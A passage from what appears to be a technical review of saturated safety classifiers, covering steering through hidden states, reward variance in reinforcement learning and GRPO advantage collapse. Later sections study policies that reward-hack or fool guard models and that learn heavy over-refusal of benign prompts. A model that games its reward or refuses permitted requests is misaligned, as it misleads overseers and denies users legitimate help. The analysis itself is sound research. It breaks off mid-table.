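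Even the exact gradient of the true probability, p(y | x), can be unhelpful. Ma and colleagues analysed data in which each class forms a bell-shaped cluster. The gradient combines the differences between the wanted class and each of the others, so it can point to a region with hardly any data. For example, it can make an image less like a violent scene by making it less like any real picture. The diffusion model's own term pulls the image back towards realistic ones, but greatly increasing the guidance scale makes that pull relatively weaker.

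Rescaling does help when the direction is good. Li and colleagues multiplied the gradient by

γ · H(uniform) / H(p)

where γ is a constant and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the labels. As the classifier becomes more confident, H(p) approaches zero and the multiplier grows. They tested this on a diffusion model that had not learned any labels, and measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower values are better, and rescaling alone improved the FID from 12.0 to 7.98. The images became somewhat less varied, with a measure of how much of the real images' range they covered falling from 0.44 to 0.40.

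The choice of multiplier also mattered. In a smaller comparison on 5,000 images, multiplying the gradient by a constant after a fixed step improved the FID only from 20.17 to 19.84, while the entropy-based multiplier improved it to 16.56. The weakened gradients evidently still contained useful information about what a bird or a flower should look like.

The gradients that a safety classifier loses to saturation may not be as useful as those of a bird classifier. Birds share features such as beaks and feathers, so an image already recognizable as a bird can still be made more birdlike. Safe outputs include nearly everything from recipes to tax advice, and they share few positive features. Once an output is clearly safe, a direction that raises the logit further may reflect little more than accidents of the training data.

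### Steering a language model through its hidden states

Gradient methods for text usually adjust a language model's hidden states, the activations it computes while it reads and writes. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, did this with GPT-2 and small classifiers for attributes such as topic or positive sentiment. Before the model chose each new token, their method computed the gradient g of log p(attribute) with respect to the activations stored from earlier tokens, and moved those activations by

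α · g / ‖g‖^γ

where α is the step size, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and γ controls how far to correct for that length. The method usually repeats this 3 to 10 times per token. If γ is 1, every step has length α, however saturated the classifier is.

The steps would normally shrink as the text acquires the attribute, but this correction keeps them the same length. Dathathri and colleagues warn that unchecked updates quickly produce unrealistic text that merely fools the classifier, so they added terms that keep the output close to what the original model would have written.

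Saturation matters even less with a linear probe, a classifier that computes its logit from a hidden state h as z = w · h + b. The gradient of z is the weight vector w everywhere, so the sigmoid can affect only how far to move. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses an existing rule that calculates this distance directly:

distance = (target logit − current logit) / ‖w‖

If the hidden state has a logit of −1, the target logit is 3 (a probability of about 0.95), and w has length 2, the rule moves the state 2 units along w. The rule does not move a state that already meets the target. The calculation does not use the sigmoid's slope.

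With a nonlinear probe, the direction depends on the current hidden state. *WAQS* (2026) uses a quadratic probe, whose gradient changes linearly with the state. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) uses a small neural network. Both methods differentiate the raw score before any sigmoid or softmax, so saturation in those functions doesn't shrink the gradient.

The math of saturation is the same for any method that follows the gradient of p or log p through hidden states. But there is little direct evidence that saturation harms this kind of steering, partly because these methods normalize the gradient or bypass the sigmoid. Ma and colleagues left extending their guidance methods to language models for future work. Measurements of saturated guard models don't provide this evidence either, because those models take finished text as input, while a probe takes another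 model's activations and may produce quite different scores.

Further evidence on whether the direction is useful is mixed. Oozeer and colleagues steered three language models towards combinations of conversational tones and debating styles. Their gradient method beat two methods based on fixed vectors in nearly every comparison. However, they scored the results mainly with another classifier of the same design, applied to the model's final layer, and this could favour a method that optimizes against such classifiers. As a check, they had a language model judge the 15 cases where their method's lead over one of the fixed-vector methods was largest, and it agreed with the classifier in 10. They also found that repeated large steps could degrade the text.

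*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that pass their activations through the same layers several times, steering along the gradient of a probe's score worked no better than steering in a random direction. The test had only 18 scored results and used very weak steering, so it can't rule out a useful effect.

A probe may also detect something other than what its developer intended. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early probes for truthfulness failed on simple changes such as negation, which suggests they had learned features that only correlated with truth in their training data. A probe for harm could similarly learn to detect alarming vocabulary. Its gradient might then be large and stable, but steering along it would replace the alarming words and leave the dangerous advice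 intact.

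## What happens when a saturated score is the reward in reinforcement learning?

A saturated score is a problem in reinforcement learning when every reply the policy is likely to write receives nearly the same score. The flat slope of the sigmoid does no direct harm, because reinforcement learning never differentiates through the classifier.

### Why equal rewards cancel out

PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms are policy-gradient methods. They rest on the identity

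∇(average reward) = average of r(y) · ∇ log π(y)

where the averages run over replies y sampled from the policy, r(y) is a reply's reward, and π(y) is the probability that the policy writes it. The only gradient on the right belongs to the policy. The reward is just a number that multiplies it.

In practice, the algorithms multiply ∇ log π(y) by the advantage r(y) − b instead of r(y), where b is the baseline. Subtracting b doesn't change the gradient on average. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so making some replies more likely must make others less likely, and ∇ log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own replies. The term with b therefore averages to zero too.

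If every reply earns the same reward c, the reward gives the policy no useful training signal, because the average of c · ∇ log π(y) over the policy's replies is zero. Without a baseline, a small sample of replies would still move the policy in a random direction, because the terms cancel only over many samples. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes this noise, because every multiplier becomes c − c = 0.

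### How a small spread slows learning

In their 2023 paper, Razin and colleagues extended this result to rewards that are only nearly equal. For a single prompt, they proved that the gradient of the average reward V obeys

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the output length in tokens and γ limits how strongly the model's logits respond to a change in its weights. Dividing the spread of the rewards by 1,000 lowers this ceiling by a factor of 100.

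The average reward doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the gradient vanishes whether the likely replies all score close to 0 or all score close to 1. Razin and colleagues expected the problem to arise when developers try to reverse something a model already does, which is often the purpose of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this weakness, because its gradient normally stays large until the model gives the desired reply a high probability.

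The Adam optimizer, which most developers use, doesn't solve the problem either. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with a small spread in scores still contribute far less than the others.

The team tested the theory on GRUE, a collection of text-generation tasks, using the older language models GPT-2 and T5. In three of the seven datasets, many inputs had rewards that were low on average and barely varied. Reinforcement learning hardly improved the model on those inputs. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied output were not enough, but a short phase of supervised fine-tuning beforehand helped. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

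A small gradient at the start of training might not matter if it grew quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ruled this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too when the reward variance is low. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is then at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum output length and the network's sensitivity to its weights. The bound applies to the training reward and to any other reward, including the one the developer cares about. The exponent matches the one in the 2023 result because the variance is the square of the standard deviation.

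Suppose a policy writes the four replies about paracetamol equally often. The better judge in that example, which gave the harmful reply 0 and the others 1, produces a reward variance of about 0.19, while the guard model's probabilities produce a variance of about 0.000000026. With everything else equal, the minimum training time is about 190 times longer with the guard model's scores, and the actual delay could exceed this minimum.

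### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. Apart from rounding, the sigmoid preserves the order of the logits, so a classifier's probabilities are as accurate as its logits even when nearly all the probabilities lie above 0.999.

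In the 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. To adapt their argument to the paracetamol example, suppose the correct order, from best to worst, is helpful, evasive, bare refusal, harmful. Judge A ranks all four correctly but gives them scores between 0.9990 and 0.9993. Judge B gives the helpful reply 1, the harmful one 0.2, the refusal 0.1 and the evasive one 0. Judge B gets half of the six pairs wrong, but the policy will quickly learn to write the helpful reply because it scores far above the others. With a million possible replies, a judge that put the best one first and reversed the order of the rest would rank only two pairs in a million correctly, and the policy could still learn faster from it than from a judge like A.

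The result depends on the reply the judge scores highest being a good one that the policy already produces fairly often. It also applies only to early training. Over a longer run, an inaccurate reward is more likely to lead to reward hacking. The result doesn't apply to best-of-N sampling, which generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest score. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there, because only the order of the scores affects which reply is kept.

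The best reward model also depends on the policy. The proof uses two reward models, each giving a high score to a single good reply and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first model's high-scoring reply but almost never the second's will improve quickly with the first model and hardly at all with the second. The reverse is true for another policy. By the same reasoning, a guard model that separates blatant threats from ordinary text could work well for an untrained model that writes both, but provide almost no signal once the policy has stopped writing threats.

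The team tested these results on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. In place of human preferences, they used scores from ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training prompts whose example replies came from the policy itself. They built a sixth by compressing the ground-truth scores while keeping their order, much as the flat end of a sigmoid does. The table shows some of the rewards, all normalized to the same scale.

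| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's replies only | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on other models' replies only | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% |

The ground-truth score rose significantly more slowly with the compressed reward than with the less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the ground truth. This advantage shrank with longer training, because the ground-truth score levelled off sooner under the imperfect rewards and could start to fall.

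After one pass, the rise in the ground-truth score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies, and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy is not a general rule. The compression in this experiment was also mild, cutting the variance by a little more than half, whereas a classifier with logits around 8 can cut it by several orders of magnitude.

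A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and the ground-truth score did not rise to match.

The theory assumes exact gradients, while real training estimates them from samples. The bound on training time covers ordinary language models, but the proofs about accuracy and about different policies use a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable logit for every possible reply. The experiments suggest that the conclusions hold without these assumptions, but they used rewards for general quality, and neither paper includes training against a saturated guard model.

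### When a whole group gets the same reward

The bounds describe training on the unmodified reward. GRPO instead divides each group's advantages by the group's standard deviation. This can make a tiny spread in rewards count as much as a large one, but it can't help when all the rewards in a group are equal, because every advantage is then 0/ε = 0. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the advantage would be undefined without ε, and that implementations set it to zero by convention.

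Groups in which every reply gets the same reward become common as a policy gets better at passing the classifier. If the reward is 0 or 1 and each reply passes independently with the same probability, the share of groups of eight replies that contain both rewards is as follows.

| Replies that pass | Mixed groups |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

At a pass rate of 99%, a batch of 32 prompts would contain two or three mixed groups on average, and the policy would write roughly 100 replies for each group it could learn from. The values in the table stay the same if passes and failures are swapped, so a policy that passes only 1% of the time has equally few mixed groups.

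In the mixed groups that remain, a lone failure gets a large negative advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that the advantage of each passing reply is the square root of the ratio of failures to passes. With one failure in a group of eight, the seven passing replies get +0.38 each, and the failing one gets −2.65. This large penalty is useful if the failing reply was harmful. But a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies would give a perfectly safe policy the same 99% pass rate, and each large penalty would then discourage a harmless reply.

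Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, measured how the signal faded in models learning to operate a phone. The share of advantages between −0.01 and 0.01 rose from 14% at the start of training to 48% later. They attribute this to the policy becoming more consistent, which makes groups of all successes or all failures common. The 0-or-1 reward works well while the policy's results still vary, so it doesn't cause the problem by itself.

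Training on prompts that the policy already passes can still help. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, kept only the maths problems that a model had solved in all eight attempts, then trained the model on them with GRPO. The average score over eight benchmarks rose from 28.2 to 28.9 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 35.8 to 38.7 for one with 4 billion. The larger model did much better on two sets of competition problems but worse on a set of science questions. One likely reason for the gains is that eight successes don't prove a perfect success rate. A problem that the model solves 95% of the time will pass this filter about two times in three, and the model's occasional failures during training will still produce mixed groups.

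### What moves the policy when the reward doesn't

A group with uniform rewards can still change the policy through the KL penalty, which *ExTra* (2026) proves is the only term left in the GRPO gradient. Hu and colleagues point out that the objective for that prompt then reduces to −β · KL, which is highest when the policy matches the starting model.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a direct test, in which researchers trained a model on 190 maths problems that it had solved in either all or none of 512 sampled solutions. The advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update, even though its coefficient β was only 0.001.

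"Dominated" here means that the KL penalty was the only term left in the gradient, even if its pull was weak. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so the KL gradient is also zero. The pull matters more once the policy has changed by learning from other prompts. In safety training, once nearly every group scores as safe, the penalty could draw the policy back towards a starting model that wrote more unsafe replies. Groups with mixed scores might then reappear and push the policy away again. If a developer sets β to zero, a uniform group has no effect.

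*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured both forces in language models trained on multi-step tasks. The team sorted the training prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and computed the gradients separately. The reward's gradient grew steadily with the variance. The gradient from the KL penalty and a second regularizer, a bonus for varied output, was the same size in every group, so these terms had the most influence where the rewards differed least. The team argues that this imbalance leads models towards reasoning that looks varied but hardly depends on the question. In their experiments, training only on the prompts with the highest variance reduced the problem.

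*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that a stalled run can be hard to spot because loss and accuracy curves may look stable. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends logging the share of groups with identical rewards, and counting groups where every response passed separately from groups where every response failed. A high share doesn't always mean learning has stopped. In one of Verma's runs, on hard competition maths, 70% of the steps had zero reward and zero loss. Verma's team nearly cancelled the run, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

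This diagnostic works for rewards of 0 or 1. If the reward is a classifier's probability, scores of 0.9990 and 0.9992 differ, so the log would show no uniform groups even if the classifier gave every response nearly the same score.

### When tiny differences become full-sized updates

Suppose a guard model gives four replies the scores 0.9990, 0.9992, 0.9995 and 0.9999. Their mean is 0.9994 and their standard deviation is about 0.00034. GRPO computes these advantages:

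| Score | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9990 | −0.0004 | −1.2 |
| 0.9992 | −0.0002 | −0.6 |
| 0.9995 | +0.0001 | +0.3 |
| 0.9999 | +0.0005 | +1.5 |

A group with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 would get the same advantages, although the differences between its scores are 1,000 times larger. The policy update is therefore the same whether the classifier scored one reply as seriously unsafe or all of them as almost perfectly safe.

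The constant ε limits this effect only when it is large compared with the standard deviation. An ε of 0.000001 shrinks the advantages by about 0.3%, while an ε of 0.0001 shrinks them by about a quarter. If a group of replies had even higher logits, its scores might have a standard deviation of 0.000001, and an ε of 0.0001 would then shrink the advantages to about 1% of their size. Developers added ε to prevent division by zero, but it also determines how small a difference the policy can learn from. The number format can matter too, because bfloat16 would round all four scores to 1 and make every advantage zero.

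For the four replies about paracetamol, the division gives the helpful reply an advantage of −1.3, the harmful one −0.5, the evasive one +0.4 and the bare refusal +1.4. Training therefore pushes the model most strongly towards refusing, and next most strongly away from the helpful, correct reply. Before normalization, the differences between their scores were too small to have much effect.

Amplifying the score differences within a group undoes much of the sigmoid's compression, which helps if the order of the scores reflects real differences in safety. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as a true value plus random noise. In that model, dividing by the standard deviation helps when the true values vary much more than the noise, and harms training when the rewards are noisy and close together. In the paper's experiments, removing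 the division improved results with graded, noisy rewards and made little difference on maths problems with exact rewards of 0 or 1.

Rewards of 0 or 1 are less sensitive to division by the standard deviation because, in a mixed group of eight, it always lies between 0.33 and 0.5. Dividing by it therefore changes the relative weight of groups by a factor of at most about 1.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) compares this with a graded reward for a recommendation system, equal to the share of 40 people who had named the recommended item. In a group with a single match, an item named by one person could receive the same advantage as an item named by all 40. In one run with this reward, the KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Training with another model was stable once the researchers had added a control on output length, so they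 consider this increase a worst case.

Other studies found less dramatic effects. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that a language model improved faster and reached a higher reward without the division. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes an "illusory advantage" that arises when reward models give similar images nearly equal scores. Normalization magnified the small differences between scores, and the generator over-optimized for them even though they didn't reflect quality. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) shows mathematically that the normalized advantage is a biased estimate of the true advantage and can be far too large when the reward variance is low.

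But dropping the division can also cause problems. *GDPO* (2026) reports on models trained to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for using the required format. With ordinary GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the correct format 76% of the time. Without the division, it never did, and its average accuracy was slightly lower. So the division can be important for balancing several rewards, even though it magnifies noise when a single reward is nearly constant.

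No study in this group used a saturated guard model as the reward, so the evidence for safety training is indirect. Whether the amplified score differences would help or harm depends on what they reflect near saturation. In the SafeAtlas-VL comparisons, people's judgments were ambiguous for items with similar scores, which suggests that much of the difference would be noise.

### When the policy itself is saturated

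A policy can also become stuck because its own probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, studied this in models that can choose a safe fallback, such as answering "I don't know", instead of risking an error. A success earns a reward of 1, a fallback earns c, which lies between 0 and 1, and an error earns 0. If p_S, p_F and p_E are the probabilities of these outcomes, the average reward is

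J = p_S + c · p_F

As any one outcome's probability p approaches 1, the gradient of J provably shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − p. Refusals phrased in hundreds of different ways would still count as one outcome.

In the simplest case, the policy has one logit per outcome, and the derivative of J with respect to the success logit is p_S(1 − J). Suppose the policy falls back 99.8% of the time, succeeds 0.1% of the time and fails 0.1% of the time, and c is 0.4. Then J is about 0.4 and the derivative is about 0.0006. The reward for success is two and a half times the reward for falling back, but the policy succeeds so rarely that the difference hardly affects the gradient.

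A policy can reach this state by following the reward. If it succeeds in only 20% of its attempts, an attempt earns 0.2 on average and a fallback earns 0.4, so training favours the fallback. The policy then makes fewer attempts and has fewer successes to learn from. In a maze task with an easily reached safe square worth 0.4, policies trained with GRPO and a related algorithm, RLOO, always chose the safe square within a few updates. RLOO was very sensitive to the value of c. At 0.1 the policy stopped using the fallback, at 0.2 it learned a little and then levelled off, and at every tested value of 0.3 or above it always fell back.

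Arora and colleagues' remedy, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with an objective based on logarithms:

(1 − c) · log p_S + c · log(1 − p_E)

The first term falls towards minus infinity as the probability of success approaches 0, and the second does so as the probability of an error approaches 1. Such terms are called log barriers because they keep an optimizer away from a boundary. In the example, taking the logarithm raises the derivative with respect to the success logit from 0.0006 to about 0.6. It has the same effect on a classifier's score close to 0.

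The proof shows that the exact gradient stays large, but training has to estimate the gradient from samples. Each reply that succeeds gets a weight of (1 − c) divided by the number of successes in the group, and each reply without an error gets c divided by the number of such replies. The algorithm adds up each reply's weights and subtracts the group's average. With one success and seven fallbacks, the success gets +0.525 and each fallback gets −0.075. With eight fallbacks, every reply has the same weight, so the subtraction leaves zero. The log barrier therefore makes better use of a rare success, but it can't produce a signal from a group that contains none. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would contain one. This may partly explain why the method worked better with more samples per problem.

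The experiments were nevertheless encouraging. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with instructions that told it how cautious to be. On AIME competition problems, its error rate fell from 79.1% when it was told always to answer to 8.9% with the most cautious instruction, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. With a smaller model and c at 0.4, RLOO produced a policy that always abstained on the training problems, while GracefulRL produced one that solved 21% of them and abstained on 58%.

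In Minesweeper, where a wrong move ends the game, caution even improved the win rate. A model trained without a reward for falling back won 67.4% of its games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With GracefulRL and c at 0.5, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. RLOO with the same c produced a model that never won and never hit a mine.

All these tasks have outcomes that a program can check reliably. In safety training, a refusal could serve as the fallback, a helpful and safe answer as the success, and a harmful answer as the error. But a guard model that only labels replies as safe or unsafe would give a refusal and a safe, helpful answer the same label, so a developer would need a second judge to separate them. If the classifier scored a harmful answer as safe, GracefulRL would also count it as a success, and its weighting would reinforce such answers especially strongly if they were rare.

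## How do models score well with a safety classifier without behaving well?

A policy can earn a high safety score for a bad reply because the objective is incomplete or because the classifier is wrong. In the paracetamol example, the guard model is right to pass the bare refusal, which is safe, but the reward doesn't measure whether the user got an answer, which the developer also wanted. The guard model is wrong to pass the reply claiming that cold remedies don't count towards the daily limit, which is dangerous. A more accurate guard model would catch the dangerous reply but still give the refusal full marks.

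### When the classifier is right but the objective is incomplete

A reinforcement-learning experiment in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much an incomplete objective can change a model's behavior. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, which can either answer directly or write out its reasoning first. The only reward, called "guard-only", was a 0 or 1 based on a guard model's verdict. A "Controversial" verdict on either the reasoning or the answer counted as a failure.

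The training prompts came from WildJailbreak, which includes both plain and disguised harmful requests. The team had Qwen3-4B answer each prompt eight times and removed prompts where the responses were all safe or all unsafe, because the policy learns nothing from a group with identical scores. This left 13,700 examples for the reasoning mode and 6,700 for the direct mode. Every remaining prompt was harmful, so the training data included no questions that the policy should have answered normally.

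A policy can learn to fool the guard model it trains against, so the team evaluated the results with two other judges: Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose language model, and WildGuard, which the team also used to count refusals. The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. The last column shows the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests.

| Mode and reward | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard |
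|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Direct, guard-only | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Direct, hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Reasoning, before training | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning, guard-only | 99.7% | 100% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| Reasoning, hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

With the guard-only reward, both judges rated almost every response safe because the policy refused so often. Refusing a harmful request is not a fault in itself, but the team does not state whether the 96.6% refusal rate includes the benign prompts. If it covers all 2,210 prompts, only about 75 did not get a refusal, so the model must have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign ones. The refusals did not carry over to every kind of task, since scores on competition maths stayed about the same and the Arena-Hard win rate fell by only one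 or two percentage points.

It may seem odd that the policy moved towards refusals, since a safe answer earns exactly the same reward. The reason is that answering is riskier. Suppose the policy refuses with probability q, refusals always pass, and its other replies pass with probability s. The average reward is then

J = q + (1 − q) · s

and its slope with respect to q is 1 − s. If 60% of the other replies pass, the slope is 0.4. As long as any of them fail, refusing more often raises the average reward, and nothing in the reward pushes the other way. False alarms add to the pressure, because a safe answer that the guard model wrongly flags also lowers s. Once every answer passes, the slope is zero, and the policy stays where it is, however often it has learned to refuse. Arora and colleagues saw a similar drift towards a safe fallback in their maze, but their fallback earned only part of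 the reward for success. Here it earns all of it.

### Adding helpfulness to the reward

The Qwen team's hybrid reward adds a second judge, a reward model called WorldPM, whose score h measures how helpful a reply is.

| Type of reply | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|
| The reasoning or the answer is unsafe | min(−10, h) |
| The answer is a refusal | min(−5, h) |
| Any other reply | h |

The reward therefore can't exceed −10 for an unsafe reply, however helpful it seems, or −5 for a refusal. With this reward, refusals fell below their original level in both modes, WildGuard still rated more than 97% of responses safe, and the Arena-Hard win rate rose. But in the reasoning mode, the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

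Qwen3-235B rated the hybrid model as less safe than WildGuard did. It judged 86.5% of the direct responses and 83.4% of the reasoning ones safe, compared with 99.7% for the model trained with the guard-only reward. Part of the gap between the judges reflects Qwen3-235B's stricter standard, since their ratings already differed by 15 to 17 points before training. Their ratings of the guard-only model probably agreed because refusals are easy to recognize as safe. Replies that engage with a harmful request and try to redirect it leave more room for disagreement.

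The penalties also make some risk worthwhile. Suppose a safe answer would have a helpfulness score of 0. If the answer passes the guard model with probability s, trying to answer earns −10(1 − s) on average, which beats the −5 for refusing whenever s is above 0.5. If the safe answer would score 5, trying is worthwhile whenever s is above one third. With a safe-answer score of 0, a developer who wanted the model to answer only when it had at least a 95% chance of passing would need a penalty of about −100 for unsafe answers. These thresholds are only illustrative, because WorldPM's typical scores may be higher or lower. The formula also doesn't make clear whether "Controversial" replies count as unsafe. If they don't, the reward is even more lenient.

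The hybrid reward corrects the objective but leaves the classifier unchanged. Suppose WorldPM gives the helpful paracetamol reply 3, the evasive one −1 and the dangerous one 2, while the refusal gets −5. The guard model rates all four safe, so these are the final rewards. GRPO's formula turns them into the following advantages.

| Reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 3 | +1.04 |
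| Evasive | −1 | −0.24 |
| Bare refusal | −5 | −1.53 |
| Subtly harmful | 2 | +0.72 |

The helpful reply now ranks first and the refusal last, as the developer wanted. But training also reinforces the dangerous reply, which looks nearly as helpful as the correct one.

### Other incomplete rewards

Training only on harmful prompts especially encourages refusal, because no prompt penalizes an unnecessary one. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a policy trained only on adversarial prompts that learned to put refusals in front of harmless requests too. In one example, such a refusal caused Llama 3.1 70B to decline a school maths problem about children chasing an ice cream truck, which it would otherwise have solved.

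Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, mixed harmless instructions into safety training to prevent over-refusal, and scored the replies for helpfulness. They compared three versions of a method that lets a model explore harmful ideas in its reasoning but rewards it for a safe final answer. The safety of the answers to harmful prompts levelled off early and was about the same in all three versions, so a developer who tracked only that would have missed the differences in helpfulness on harmless prompts. In the simplest version, helpfulness fell as the harmful reasoning spread to ordinary requests.

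Penalizing refusals is not enough either, because a model can avoid refusing and still give short or unhelpful answers. In the Jev experiments, Lee and colleagues penalized refusals on benign and borderline prompts in every run. When the reward for harmful prompts was Jev's probability of safety, the two final Llama models won only 23% and 34% of comparisons with the starting model on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. Adding a helpfulness score on the benign prompts raised the win rates to 59% and 53%. It also lowered the share of successful attacks on HarmBench from 4.0% and 15.3% to 1.7% and 3.3%. Before training, the share was 28.7%.

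The penalty did not even reliably prevent refusals. In two runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal rate on a set of difficult but safe prompts rose from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in the other.

Over-refusal can arise without a classifier. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward was a rule that scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. Under this reward, a separate judge classed 42.6% of a 2-billion-parameter model's outputs as reward hacking on clear-cut inputs and 48.1% on ambiguous ones. When the reward also compared outputs with keywords from a reference answer, these figures fell to 25.5% and 30.6%.

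Another term, which used keywords to check whether the answer described the image, raised them again to 27.7% and 36.7%. An extra term helps only if it measures what the developer intends. Larger models were less prone to hacking, but with the simplest reward, 54.9% of a 32-billion-parameter model's outputs were still worse than its outputs before reinforcement learning.

### An early case with both problems

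In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues found both an incomplete objective and a wrong classifier in the same system. They measured the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model that continues a given text, using Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments. To make the model less toxic, they removed high-scoring documents from its training data, discarded outputs that a second classifier flagged, and steered the model with the Plug and Play method.

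At first, 87% of toxic prompts led to at least one continuation with a toxicity score above 0.5 in 25 attempts. Combining the strictest data filter with the output filter reduced this to 8%, and reduced the figure for non-toxic prompts from 44% to 1%. Human raters also found the models less toxic on average, so the improvement was real.

But the remaining high scores became less reliable signs of toxicity. After the strongest interventions, the raters considered most continuations scoring above 0.75 harmless. Among the outputs of the model with the strictest data filter, 30% of those scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Successful detoxification removes text that the classifier correctly flags, so false alarms make up a growing share of the text still flagged. Suppose 80 of 100 flagged texts are toxic. If training eliminates 75 of those but only 5 of the 20 harmless ones, 15 of the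 remaining 20 are false alarms. Lowering the score further would mostly suppress harmless text.

The objective was also incomplete, because a toxicity score does not measure how well a model can write about different people or in different dialects. The team assessed this with the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts text less accurately. Training on only the 22% of documents that passed the strictest filter raised the loss for every kind of text they tested. The loss rose more for sentences about female actors than for sentences about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well. It also rose more for text about marginalized ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in a dialect closer to that of white Americans.

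Welbl and colleagues also proved that a small rise in loss doesn't rule out such damage. If an output filter lets through at least a fraction ε of the model's texts, it can raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most

−ln(ε) / n

For a filter that passes at least one text in ten, the limit on a 100-token text is 0.023. The same limit would apply even if the classifier flagged every mention of a female actor, so a developer could nearly eliminate a subject from a model's output and this measure would barely change.

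### Why a confident score can be wrong

A guard model learns from a limited set of texts but returns a probability for any text at all, and that probability is not a measure of how familiar the text is. The last layer is linear, with weights w. Moving the text's internal representation h a distance d in a fixed direction u, a vector of length 1, therefore changes the logit by

d · (w · u)

Suppose a classifier applies weights w to a text's hidden representation h, and h moves in a unit direction u for which w · u is 0.5. Moving 20 units from the decision threshold raises the logit from 0 to 10 and the score from 0.5 to 0.99995. The move may end in a region with no training examples, where the developer has no evidence about the right label. Many current language models rescale h to a limited length, which limits the logit, but an unfamiliar text can still be as far from the threshold as an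 ordinary one and receive an equally confident score.

A test set of ordinary replies will contain few unsafe texts that the classifier scores as safe. An optimizer searches for high scores wherever they occur, so it can find errors that the test set missed.

A flat score can also give a false impression of robustness. If a reply scores 0.9997 and small edits barely change that, the verdict seems secure. What matters for security, however, is how large a change would carry the reply across the threshold. If the logit changes at a roughly constant rate, this distance is

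distance to threshold = |z| / ‖∇z‖

The slope of the sigmoid does not appear in this formula. Compare two classifiers that both pass a reply:

| | Logit | Gradient length of the logit | Gradient length of the score | Distance to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 8 | 4 | 0.0013 | 2 |
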